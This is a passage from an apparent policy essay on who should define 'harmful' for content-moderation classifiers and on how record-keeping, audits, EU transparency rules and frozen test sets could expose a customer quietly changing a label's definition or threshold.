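When Apple changed its guidelines, TransPerfect's annotators needed the new version, and the edits became public after Politico obtained both versions. A customer that uses a policy prompt may not need to tell any annotators about a change. A manager could add "criticism of our executives" to the list of harms in the morning and delete it that evening. The posts removed that day would stay down, but there would be no new labels or retrained model to examine for the reason, and no copy of the rule unless someone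 had saved the prompt.

Someone who edits a prompt may not realise that the edit affects enforcement. An engineer might turn a policy's paragraphs into bullet points just to tidy it, but Palla and colleagues found that such a change can alter decisions. They recommend keeping a history of every prompt and the reasons for each edit, though they recognise that documenting every small change would be a burden.

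## Who should decide what counts as harmful?

With a policy prompt, a customer can define "harmful" in one sentence. Lawmakers, the groups a label affects, the general public and readers could all claim the right to define it instead.

People can disagree about whether even a short comment is harmful. "Twink" is slang for a slim, young-looking gay man. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023). One said the word is derogatory when a straight person uses it about a gay person, but might not be between gay people. Suppose a gay man comments "What a twink" under a friend's public holiday photo. The friend laughs, but a gay teenager who has heard the word as an insult at school reports the comment.

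### The company that runs the service

A dating app for gay men and a children's reading club need different rules, and the people who run each service know what it is for. American law mostly lets them decide what counts as harmful. Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control*, note that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act lets platforms police their users without being liable for mistakes. Users who dislike the rules can leave, which gives the company a reason to listen to their complaints.

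*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) models that pressure mathematically. People leave when they see too much speech they object to, so a platform that refuses to moderate may end up with a much smaller community. The platform's best policy also depends on the range of speech its leaders or advertisers prefer, but it may be to allow a narrower or wider range than that, depending on who the users are. Threatening to leave would do little to protect a group too small to affect the size of the community.

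Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. Two of the interviewees had quit Twitter after seeing too much harmful content. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) says that activists often can't leave because they depend on social media to spread their message. People who leave can still be the subject of posts they no longer see, and a rival service may use the same classifier.

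A defender of the company's authority could reply that people can leave together. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this to a dinner party that splits up because nobody can agree on a restaurant. A group that an AI system serves badly could pool its money and build another. This is realistic for a discussion forum but much less so for a network people join because everyone else is there. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that splitting can divide people unnecessarily and that a government may need one system for all its citizens.

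Companies seem to want a better justification for suppressing speech than owning the platform. According to a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they are unwilling to say they do it to maximise shareholder value, and this has led Facebook towards international law.

### Law and human rights

A company that follows the law can cite an outside authority, and in a democracy voters can change that law. But many disputed posts are legal, and the laws of different countries conflict. Two people whom Jhaver and colleagues interviewed also feared that government involvement would lead to politically motivated censorship. International human rights law avoids some of these problems. *Neutral Governance* calls it an intuitively attractive way to limit corporate power, because it is as global as the platforms and its standards are widely respected.

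The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the main treaty on free expression. *But Facebook's Not a Country* explains that, with two exceptions, the treaty does not specify which speech to restrict. It requires any restriction to be transparent, to limit expression as little as possible, and to serve one of five purposes: national security, public order, public health, morals, or the rights and reputations of others. A platform that hid the comment about the friend would have to name one of these purposes and explain why a milder step, such as letting the friend delete it himself, would not be enough.

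Governments wrote the treaty to limit their own power, so it does not apply neatly to companies. A company may want to remove a post for profit, which is not one of the five purposes. "Morals" and "the rights of others" are also broad enough to support opposite decisions. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, douek (2021) asks why companies obsessed with growth have been so quick to accept a supposed constraint, and finds both encouraging and less encouraging explanations. One discouraging possibility is that the standard lets them keep most of their existing rules.

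Another objection is that no world legislature makes international law. The covenant requires countries to prohibit hate speech, but the United States did not accept that requirement when it ratified the covenant. The Cato Institute points out that an American platform therefore can't claim the covenant gives its hate speech rules democratic approval at home.

Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* replies that such criticism relies on a traditional division between states and everyone else. A company can adopt a procedure that no treaty requires of it. This answers the objection that the law was meant for states, but not that its terms are vague. Human rights law is more useful for exposing a badly justified restriction than for choosing between two carefully justified definitions of "hateful".

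### The people the label affects

Members of a targeted group often know whether someone is reclaiming a slur or answering an attack. Luther and colleagues argue that automated systems lack this context, so they miss hate against marginalised people and remove those people's replies. One activist asked, "Why is that person allowed to hate, but I'm not allowed to defend people?"

A majority vote gives little weight to what a small group knows about harm. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a jury of 12 people drawn at random will include none of its members 54% of the time (0.95^12). When one member gets a seat, the other 11 can outvote them. Reserving seats for the group, or giving its votes more weight, would protect it better.

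But someone has to decide who the affected group is. For the comment, the group might be gay men in general, those who use the word among friends, or those who have had it shouted at them. For the watermelon picture, both Palestinians and Jews could say the label affects them. Whoever picks the panel can therefore largely determine its answer.

Luther and colleagues' panel illustrates the difficulty. They recruited activists in Germany through social movements and asked them three rounds of questions about moderation tools. Of the 58 who completed the first round, 40 finished all three. The panel leaned progressive, and the researchers acknowledge that people who already favoured such tools may have been more likely to stay. The activists were sensible people to ask about protection from abuse, but a platform that let them define "hateful" would be adopting their politics as well as drawing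 on their experience.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest fairer ways to choose who decides, such as drawing a representative sample, holding elections, or letting people delegate their vote to someone they trust. Each method still requires a list of eligible people. Supporters of reserved seats can reply that the usual practice is worse, because the mix of annotators often depends on who happened to take the job.

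### A jury of predicted opinions

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a classifier that makes its operator choose whose opinions count. They used the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey, which run from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet. It works like a film recommendation service, combining the comment's text with the annotator's past ratings and characteristics such as race, gender and politics.
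2. The operator fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in them, for example six women and six men.
3. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries.
4. It reports the verdict of the median jury, and how often other juries with the same make-up would have decided differently.

The model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Because the model predicts each person's rating instead of a single "Black opinion", it can also represent disagreement within a group.

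Suppose the model predicts that gay jurors would rate the holiday comment 0.3 on average and other jurors would rate it 1.5. Gordon and colleagues counted an average of 1 or more as toxic.

| Gay jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.4 | Toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 1.1 | Toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 0.9 | Not toxic |

Replacing two jurors, so that six are gay instead of four, reverses the verdict even though nobody's opinion changes. Gordon and colleagues' program can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses a verdict, so the operator can see how much a decision depends on who is on the jury.

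The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to choose juries, and could use the choices of 16. The proportion of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's. Annotators had disagreed more often about the comments on which the decisions differed (46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest).

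The 13.6% reflects both the jury's make-up and the jury model's greater accuracy at predicting ratings. When the jurors were the people who had rated a comment, the jury model's average error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Running the jury model first with the original mix of annotators and then with each moderator's jury would separate the two effects. The figure also can't show that the new decisions were better, because that depends on whose opinion ought to count.

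The moderators based their choice of jurors on value judgements. Thirteen wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten favoured groups that the sample comments attacked. One gave fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They want operators to publish the jury's make-up and let outsiders try other juries.

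An operator can also vary the jury by topic, for example by reserving six seats for women when a post contains "#metoo". Who is affected then depends on the code that matches topics to groups, which will miss posts on the same topic that don't use the hashtag. The program only predicts the jurors' ratings, so the jurors haven't heard each other's arguments or agreed to judge the post. Gordon and colleagues worry that a platform could blame such a jury for decisions that remain the platform's responsibility.

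### A representative public

Rules on a large platform affect almost everyone, which is a good reason to give everyone an equal say. Most people agree on some of these rules. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* describes a survey of about 13,500 people in ten countries in autumn 2024. It found that 79% of all respondents, and 63% of Americans, wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence.

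Contested labels divide the public much more. Only 17% would let users post offensive content to criticise certain groups, ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States. Views also differ widely within countries. Boston University's *Leery of Government Regulation, Americans Want Social Media to Police Misinformation* (2024) found that 79% of Democrats supported removing unverified information, compared with 49% of Republicans. A global platform that polled its users would impose some countries' standards on others, and polling each country separately could still leave half the population unhappy.

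The public doesn't clearly want this responsibility either. In the Oxford survey, 35% of respondents said platforms should be mainly responsible for making social media safe, 31% said individual citizens and 30% said governments.

Supporters of public control can reply that people who are outvoted at least got to vote, unlike people subject to a company's private policy. Minorities can also have protected rights, as they do in most democracies. But then the public no longer decides everything, and someone must decide which rights to protect.

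### Why combining opinions involves a choice

Even if everyone agreed on who should vote, the result could depend on the counting method. Social choice theory studies ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues apply it to training language models on human ratings. One of their examples has 23 voters and three options, which could be leaving a post up, adding a warning, or removing it.

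| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leave up | Warning | Remove |
| 4 | Leave up | Remove | Warning |
| 9 | Warning | Remove | Leave up |
| 4 | Remove | Leave up | Warning |
| 2 | Remove | Warning | Leave up |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Removal wins with 25 points, ahead of the warning with 24 and leaving the post up with 20. Instant runoff instead eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is removal with six. Four of those six votes then go to leaving the post up, which beats the warning by 12 to 11.

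A third method, ranked pairs, compares two options at a time. Leaving the post up beats the warning by 12 to 11, the warning beats removal by 13 to 10, and removal beats leaving the post up by 15 to 8. Because these majorities form a cycle, ranked pairs ignores the narrowest one, 12 to 11, and the warning wins. Each of the three options therefore wins under one of the methods, with the same votes.

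The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method for combining people's rankings of three or more options must let one person's preferences always prevail if it meets three conditions. The method accepts any set of individual rankings and always produces a complete and consistent collective one, it ranks A above B whenever everybody does, and it decides between A and B only by how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to drop the last condition and let opinions about another option affect the choice between A and B.

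The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". It also matters less when people judge the options on a shared scale. The circle in the example arises because eight voters rank the warning last. If everyone who preferred one extreme ranked the warning second, the majorities could not form a circle.

But yes-or-no answers can clash when a rule has several parts. Suppose a post breaks the rule if it contains a slur and uses it to demean someone.

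| Annotator | Is it a slur? | Does it demean? | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A platform that collects votes on each part will remove the post, and one that collects verdicts will keep it.

The way options are listed can also change which one wins. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Similarly, a manager who split "remove" into "remove with notice" and "remove without notice" could cause "leave up" to win.

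Annotators who know how the organisers will combine their ratings may also exaggerate. If two people rate a post 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the average is 5. The third person can pull the average down to 4 by answering 0. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't change it. But the median also ignores how strongly the third person disagrees, which makes it a poor way to protect a minority.

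Social choice theory can show which methods would let a small group be outvoted every time and which would reward exaggeration, but it can't settle whether the gay teenager's opinion should count for more than the friend's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes later work that uses the theory to prove that some training methods violate desirable conditions, and argues for fair principles that take account of people's different values.

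### A filter for each reader

Letting readers filter their own feeds would avoid the need for a collective decision about what counts as harmful, because one reader could hide a comment that another still sees. In November 2022, Jhaver and Zhang asked 984 American adults to choose between platform-wide removal and personal settings. Small majorities chose personal settings for hate speech (52.4%), violent content (52%) and sexual content (55.3%).

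Luther and colleagues cite Jhaver and Zhang's survey as showing that users prefer personal tools, but for hate speech and violence the lead is within the margin of error of about three points. People who wanted no moderation could also choose personal tools and turn the filter off. When Jhaver and Zhang asked about each approach separately, 72.8% supported platform bans on hate speech and 69.9% supported personal tools, so many people want both.

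Respondents thought hate speech influenced other people more than themselves (5.28 against 3.89 on a seven-point scale). The more influence they thought it had on others, the more likely they were to choose platform-wide removal. Jhaver and Zhang suspect that respondents overestimate this influence, but respondents are right that a personal filter doesn't protect anyone else. If a post urges people to attack a mosque, hiding it doesn't make a worshipper safer. One woman interviewed by Jhaver and colleagues, who had received rape threats, wanted to keep seeing threats because they might warn her of real danger.

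Personal filters also take work. One interviewee said that after a day at work he would not want to "click so much". Others pointed out that children and people with few technical skills may be unable to set up a filter, so they would depend on the platform's default.

Most existing tools let the platform define what is harmful. A slider marked "toxicity" lets readers choose how much toxic content to see, but the company's classifier determines what counts as toxic. Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees found the term ambiguous and couldn't tell how one level differed from the next. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) recommends letting users describe, as specifically as they like, what they want to avoid. A reader could then write, "Hide 'twink' when a stranger says it to me", although the filter would need a way to identify strangers.

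The activists in Luther and colleagues' study wanted to be able to check what a filter had done. For comments, their highest-ranked feature let them choose whether to remove detected hate speech, blur it, cover it with a warning or save it for later. The researchers present such tools as an addition to platform-wide removal. The people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed agreed that platforms should remove calls to violence for everyone.

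### One comment, five decisions

The table shows how each answer applies to the comment under the holiday photo and to the same words from a hostile stranger, assuming the public mostly knows the word as an insult.

| Who decides | From the friend | From a hostile stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Stays on a gay dating app, may go on a family photo site | The same, if the classifier reads only the text |
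| Human rights law | Stays, since the friend can delete it himself | Probably stays, unless it is part of a campaign of harassment |
| Gay users | Stays if most of the panel use the word themselves | Goes |
| A representative public | Goes | Goes |
| Each reader | The friend sees it and the teenager hides it | The friend can hide it, but other readers still see it |

The public and the panel of gay users disagree about the friend's comment but agree about the stranger's. A classifier that can't tell who is speaking will therefore get one of the two comments wrong by the panel's standard, however carefully the platform chose the panel.

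A platform could combine the answers, for example by removing threats for everyone, asking affected groups to help define slurs, and leaving the rest to personal filters. The order would matter, because the friend can't use his settings to restore a comment the platform has already removed, while the teenager can still hide one that it leaves up. That is a good reason to leave insults to readers' filters where possible, but not threats, because hiding a threat doesn't stop anyone from carrying it out.

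## What keeps a customer from bending a label unseen?

A customer who pays for a classifier can often change its definition of "harmful" without telling anyone. An outside tester could catch the change, but the customer or the platform usually pays the tester too. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects a tester's honesty comes from factories in India.

### Who pays the inspector

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who takes readings three times a year and reports them to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than the cost of collecting and analysing all the samples. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer that auditors often skipped measurements and reported numbers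 anyway.

The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment with 473 factories. For two years, about half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

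Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories that had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, such as losing their electricity. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

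The researchers tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Gujarat started assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments.

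The same conflict of interest probably exists with classifiers. A tester who tells a client that its detector flags too many real people may lose the next contract to one who doesn't. Repeat readings work less well for labels than for pollution. A chimney emits a definite amount of sulphur dioxide, so an engineer can check an auditor's figure, but two honest panels can disagree about whether a post is hateful. Repeat labelling can show whether annotators applied the written rule, but not whether the rule is good. A bonus for matching the checkers could also reward annotators for guessing the checkers' opinions, much as the scoring software in Venezuela rewarded workers for guessing the client's.

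Unlike the factories in Gujarat, which could not change the legal pollution limit, a customer can rewrite the rule, and the classifier will then pass an honest test against the new version. It is also harder to choose who should oversee the audits. A pollution regulator is a natural choice for pollution audits, but a government that asks platforms to remove posts should not pick the auditor of an "extremism" classifier.

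### Ten requirements for a measuring tool

After studying Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for any tool that replaces it in research. The requirements are meant mainly to meet researchers' needs, but several would also make a customer's influence easier to see.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Would it expose a customer's influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind each result, with a version people can cite | Yes |
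| Validity | A statement of which construct the tool measures and where it stops applying | Yes |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation | No |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | No |
| Multilinguality | Separate test results for each language | Only if the change affects some languages more than others |
| Independence | Open-source software that no vendor controls, kept separate from whatever it evaluates | It would limit the influence |
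| Transparency | Model weights, training data and annotation guidelines open to outside audit | Yes |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with affected groups, with their disagreements preserved | Only if the groups can see later edits |
| Accountability | Continuous audits by independent people, with findings and fixes published | Yes |
| Sustainability | Funding from several sources, so that no funder can end the tool by leaving | It would limit the influence |

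A written definition of what a label covers would show, for example, that a client's rule on racist images leaves out antisemitic ones. Published guidelines would show how annotators are meant to apply the rule, and version records would show when the definition or the guidelines changed. Keeping the classifier independent of the company whose product it grades would prevent that company from adjusting it. Outside audits would test whether the published documents match what the system does.

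Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, offers a model labelled "latest", which OpenAI can replace without changing the name. The research group EleutherAI keeps good version records for its collection of language model tests. Contributors raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that affects results, and they record the date and a description of the change.

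A record of this kind would still leave out who wanted the change. Politico obtained two versions of Apple's guidelines, but neither showed who had requested the edits. A more useful entry might read: "3 March. Added 'criticism of executives' to the list of harms, at the request of the client's communications team. This changed the labels of 41 of our 1,000 test posts." The entry should also include the threshold and, if the system uses a policy prompt, the full prompt.

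The company could falsify its records. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) altered a sample record of a disputed label so that a split vote looked unanimous, and the altered record passed all four of his automatic checks. He also cites a survey of people who keep such records, one of whom described colleagues changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. Altering records later would be harder if the company had to send each entry to an outside body on the day it changed the label.

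### What European law records

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or an account. Online platforms must also file a copy, without personal data, in a public database.

The database's form has 35 fields, which Brandes compared with ten questions he thinks a record of a decision should answer. The form records whether software detected the post, whether software made the decision, which rule applied and what the platform did. It has no field for how to reproduce the decision. Doing that would require at least the score, the threshold and the model's version, so the database seems to leave them out. It can show that software removed a post, but not that the same software would have left the post up a week earlier.

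*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. The European Commission also keeps dated copies of large platforms' terms, so researchers can look up the public wording in force on the day of a removal. These copies would show a change like Meta's rewrite of its hate speech policy, but not a change to the longer instructions that moderators follow.

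The statements often contain less than the form allows. Brandes examined 25 of them, one per platform, and found no free text explaining why the item broke the rule in 18, or in 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) also found problems, with all eight platforms it studied departing from the Commission's reporting instructions.

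Even the field for automated decisions can be unreliable. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that X reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but none of its statements in the database mentioned automation. X's auditor still found that X had met its duty to file statements, apparently because the auditor checked only whether X had filed them, not whether they were accurate.

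### Audits that the platform buys

The largest platforms and search engines must have an independent audit every year. They choose and pay the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, criticised how the company assessed the risks its service creates. X declined to follow the recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same duties. It then hired BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, considers the switch conspicuous because BDO belongs to an industry group whose guidance recommends withholding such opinions. The switch doesn't prove that X wanted a lenient auditor, since companies can have other reasons to change firms, and some EU audit rules even require it. But if auditors were assigned at random, they could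 not lose the work by criticising X.

Platforms pay for their own audits, yet 19 of the 23 services audited in the second year received negative opinions, according to the trade magazine Compact (2026). But the faults Zornetta describes from the first year were mostly missing figures, wrong totals and late filings, which don't show whether anyone had changed a guideline or threshold. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms also supplied some of the standards the auditors used. For example, the law requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay", and YouTube's auditors measured this against the company's own target of four days, which YouTube missed for 14% of statements.

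The auditors' methods come from finance. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) explain that auditors inspect documents, interview managers and check that controls work at the time of the visit. These methods suit a company's accounts better than software that changes between visits. An auditor could confirm that a platform has a procedure for approving new thresholds without learning that the platform had halved one since the last visit. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing the systems directly, by simulating users and recording what the software does.

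### What appeals could add

An appeal tests one decision against the current rule, so it can't reveal that the rule has changed. But published totals could reveal a lower threshold. In the invented example about Meta's cut-offs, suppose one in ten of the wrongly hidden comments leads to a successful appeal.

| | Comments hidden | Wrongly hidden | Successful appeals | Successful appeals as a share of hidden comments |
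|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 80% threshold, four times as many comments | 400 | 40 | 4 | 1% |
| 40% threshold | 400 | 160 | 16 | 4% |

Researchers can't tell from the number of removals alone whether the threshold was lowered or hateful comments surged, but they can use the share of successful appeals to distinguish the two. That share would also rise if the model had become less accurate, so they would still need to ask the platform about the cause. People would have to decide the appeals. Software had rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video, and a classifier that reviews its own decisions will tend to repeat its mistakes.

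Current reporting falls short of this. Zornetta found that more than half of the platforms did not fully meet the requirements for reporting on out-of-court disputes and account suspensions, and that X left the reasons for users' complaints out of its report. The first reports on a common template were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template may at least make platforms easier to compare.

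### Government requests and outside reviewers

Publishing government requests would expose pressure from officials who do not pay for the classifier. Meta's figures leave out reports that officials file under Meta's own rules. A useful table would list, for each government, the number of posts reported, the rule cited, the share removed, and whether the removals were used as training data. Meta could publish this table without identifying any user, but it would omit informal contacts, such as a call to a sympathetic policy director.

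The EU database has a field for the source of a report, but the platform fills it in. In one statement that Brandes examined, the platform cited a violation report but gave its own initiative as the source. If a platform recorded an official's report this way, nobody could find it in the database.

Outside reviewers can recommend better records, but they depend on the company to act. Meta acted on BSR's concerns about Arabic dialects within about two years, but took longer to act on BSR's advice to count officials' reports separately. X rejected its auditor's recommendations on risk altogether. These cases show that a company can accept a review and still postpone the disclosure that would let outsiders check on it, though they are too few to establish a general rule.

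The Oversight Board made 17 recommendations in April 2025, according to SMEX. It asked Meta to assess how its new hate speech rules affected human rights, to publish updates every six months, and to make its transparency reports comparable over time. Meta acknowledged its looser rules in its next report to the EU on the risks of its services, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. But Meta had already announced those rules months earlier, so the acknowledgment doesn't show that its reports would reveal an unannounced change to a guideline or a threshold.

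### Which safeguard catches which change

The table compares each safeguard with the five points at which people decide what a label means. Its entries are based on the assumption that companies fill in their records honestly.

| Safeguard | Definition | Guideline | Labels | Model | Threshold and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of public terms | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
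| Full version record, naming who asked | Catches | Catches | Catches new annotators, misses a new reading of the rule | Catches | Catches |
| EU statements of reasons | Partly, by citing a rule | Misses | Misses | Misses | Show the action, not the threshold |
| EU audits in their current form | Partly | Partly | Miss | Miss | Miss undocumented changes |
| Published results of appeals | Miss | Miss | Miss | Partly | Partly |
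| Published government requests | Catch requests for a new rule | Miss | Catch requested removals used in training | Miss | Catch requested removals |
| Outside review of single cases | Partly | Partly | Misses | Misses | Partly |
| Frozen test set, relabelled and rescored by outsiders | Catches the effect | Catches the effect | Catches the effect | Catches the effect | Catches the effect |

The full version record and the frozen test set are the broadest safeguards, and each makes up for a weakness of the other. The test set can show that decisions have changed, but not who wanted the change. The record gives the cause of the change, but a dishonest company can falsify it. If the test shows a change that isn't in the record, the auditor knows what to ask about. Gujarat's engineers caught false readings in a similar way, by comparing the auditors' figures with their own.

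A random test set can miss a narrow edit. If a new rule affects one post in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 posts will contain no affected post about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000). Testers should add posts about subjects the customer has a stake in, such as its executives, its largest advertisers and the governments it deals with. They should also keep those posts secret, or the customer could make the classifier handle just those posts correctly.

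A monthly test will usually miss an edit that lasts one day, however good the test posts are. For an auditor to catch such an edit, the system would have to store a version code with every decision, which the auditor could use to look up the prompt, model and threshold that produced that decision.

### Evasion and cost

Companies object that published rules help people evade them. This is a serious concern for detection methods. If spammers know that a platform looks for fifty accounts on one device, they will buy more devices. Someone who knows the exact threshold and can see the scores can also reword a post until it scores just below the limit.

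The objection is much weaker for definitions and guidelines. If someone reads that a platform bans comparing people to vermin and leaves the comparison out, the rule has worked. Some people will look for gaps and use coded insults instead, but they can also find gaps by posting and seeing what disappears, so secrecy mostly hurts users who want to follow the rules. A platform could publish its definitions, its guidelines and the date of every change, and give detection signals and exact thresholds only to auditors. Under European law, affected users already get details that the public database leaves out.

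Independence also costs money. Auditors' fees in Gujarat nearly doubled, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's total cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. They could put a dollar value on the harm from pollution, but nobody can do that for the harm from a bent label. Hartmann and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their own proposal.

Regular testing need not be expensive for a large company. If each rating cost 20 cents, an invented price, having ten people relabel 1,000 posts would cost $2,000. The largest platforms already pay for annual audits, so choosing the auditor at random and paying from a common fund might add little to the cost. A small forum might not be able to afford $2,000, but forums that use the same vendor's classifier could share one test of the model. Each forum would then need to record only its own prompt and threshold.
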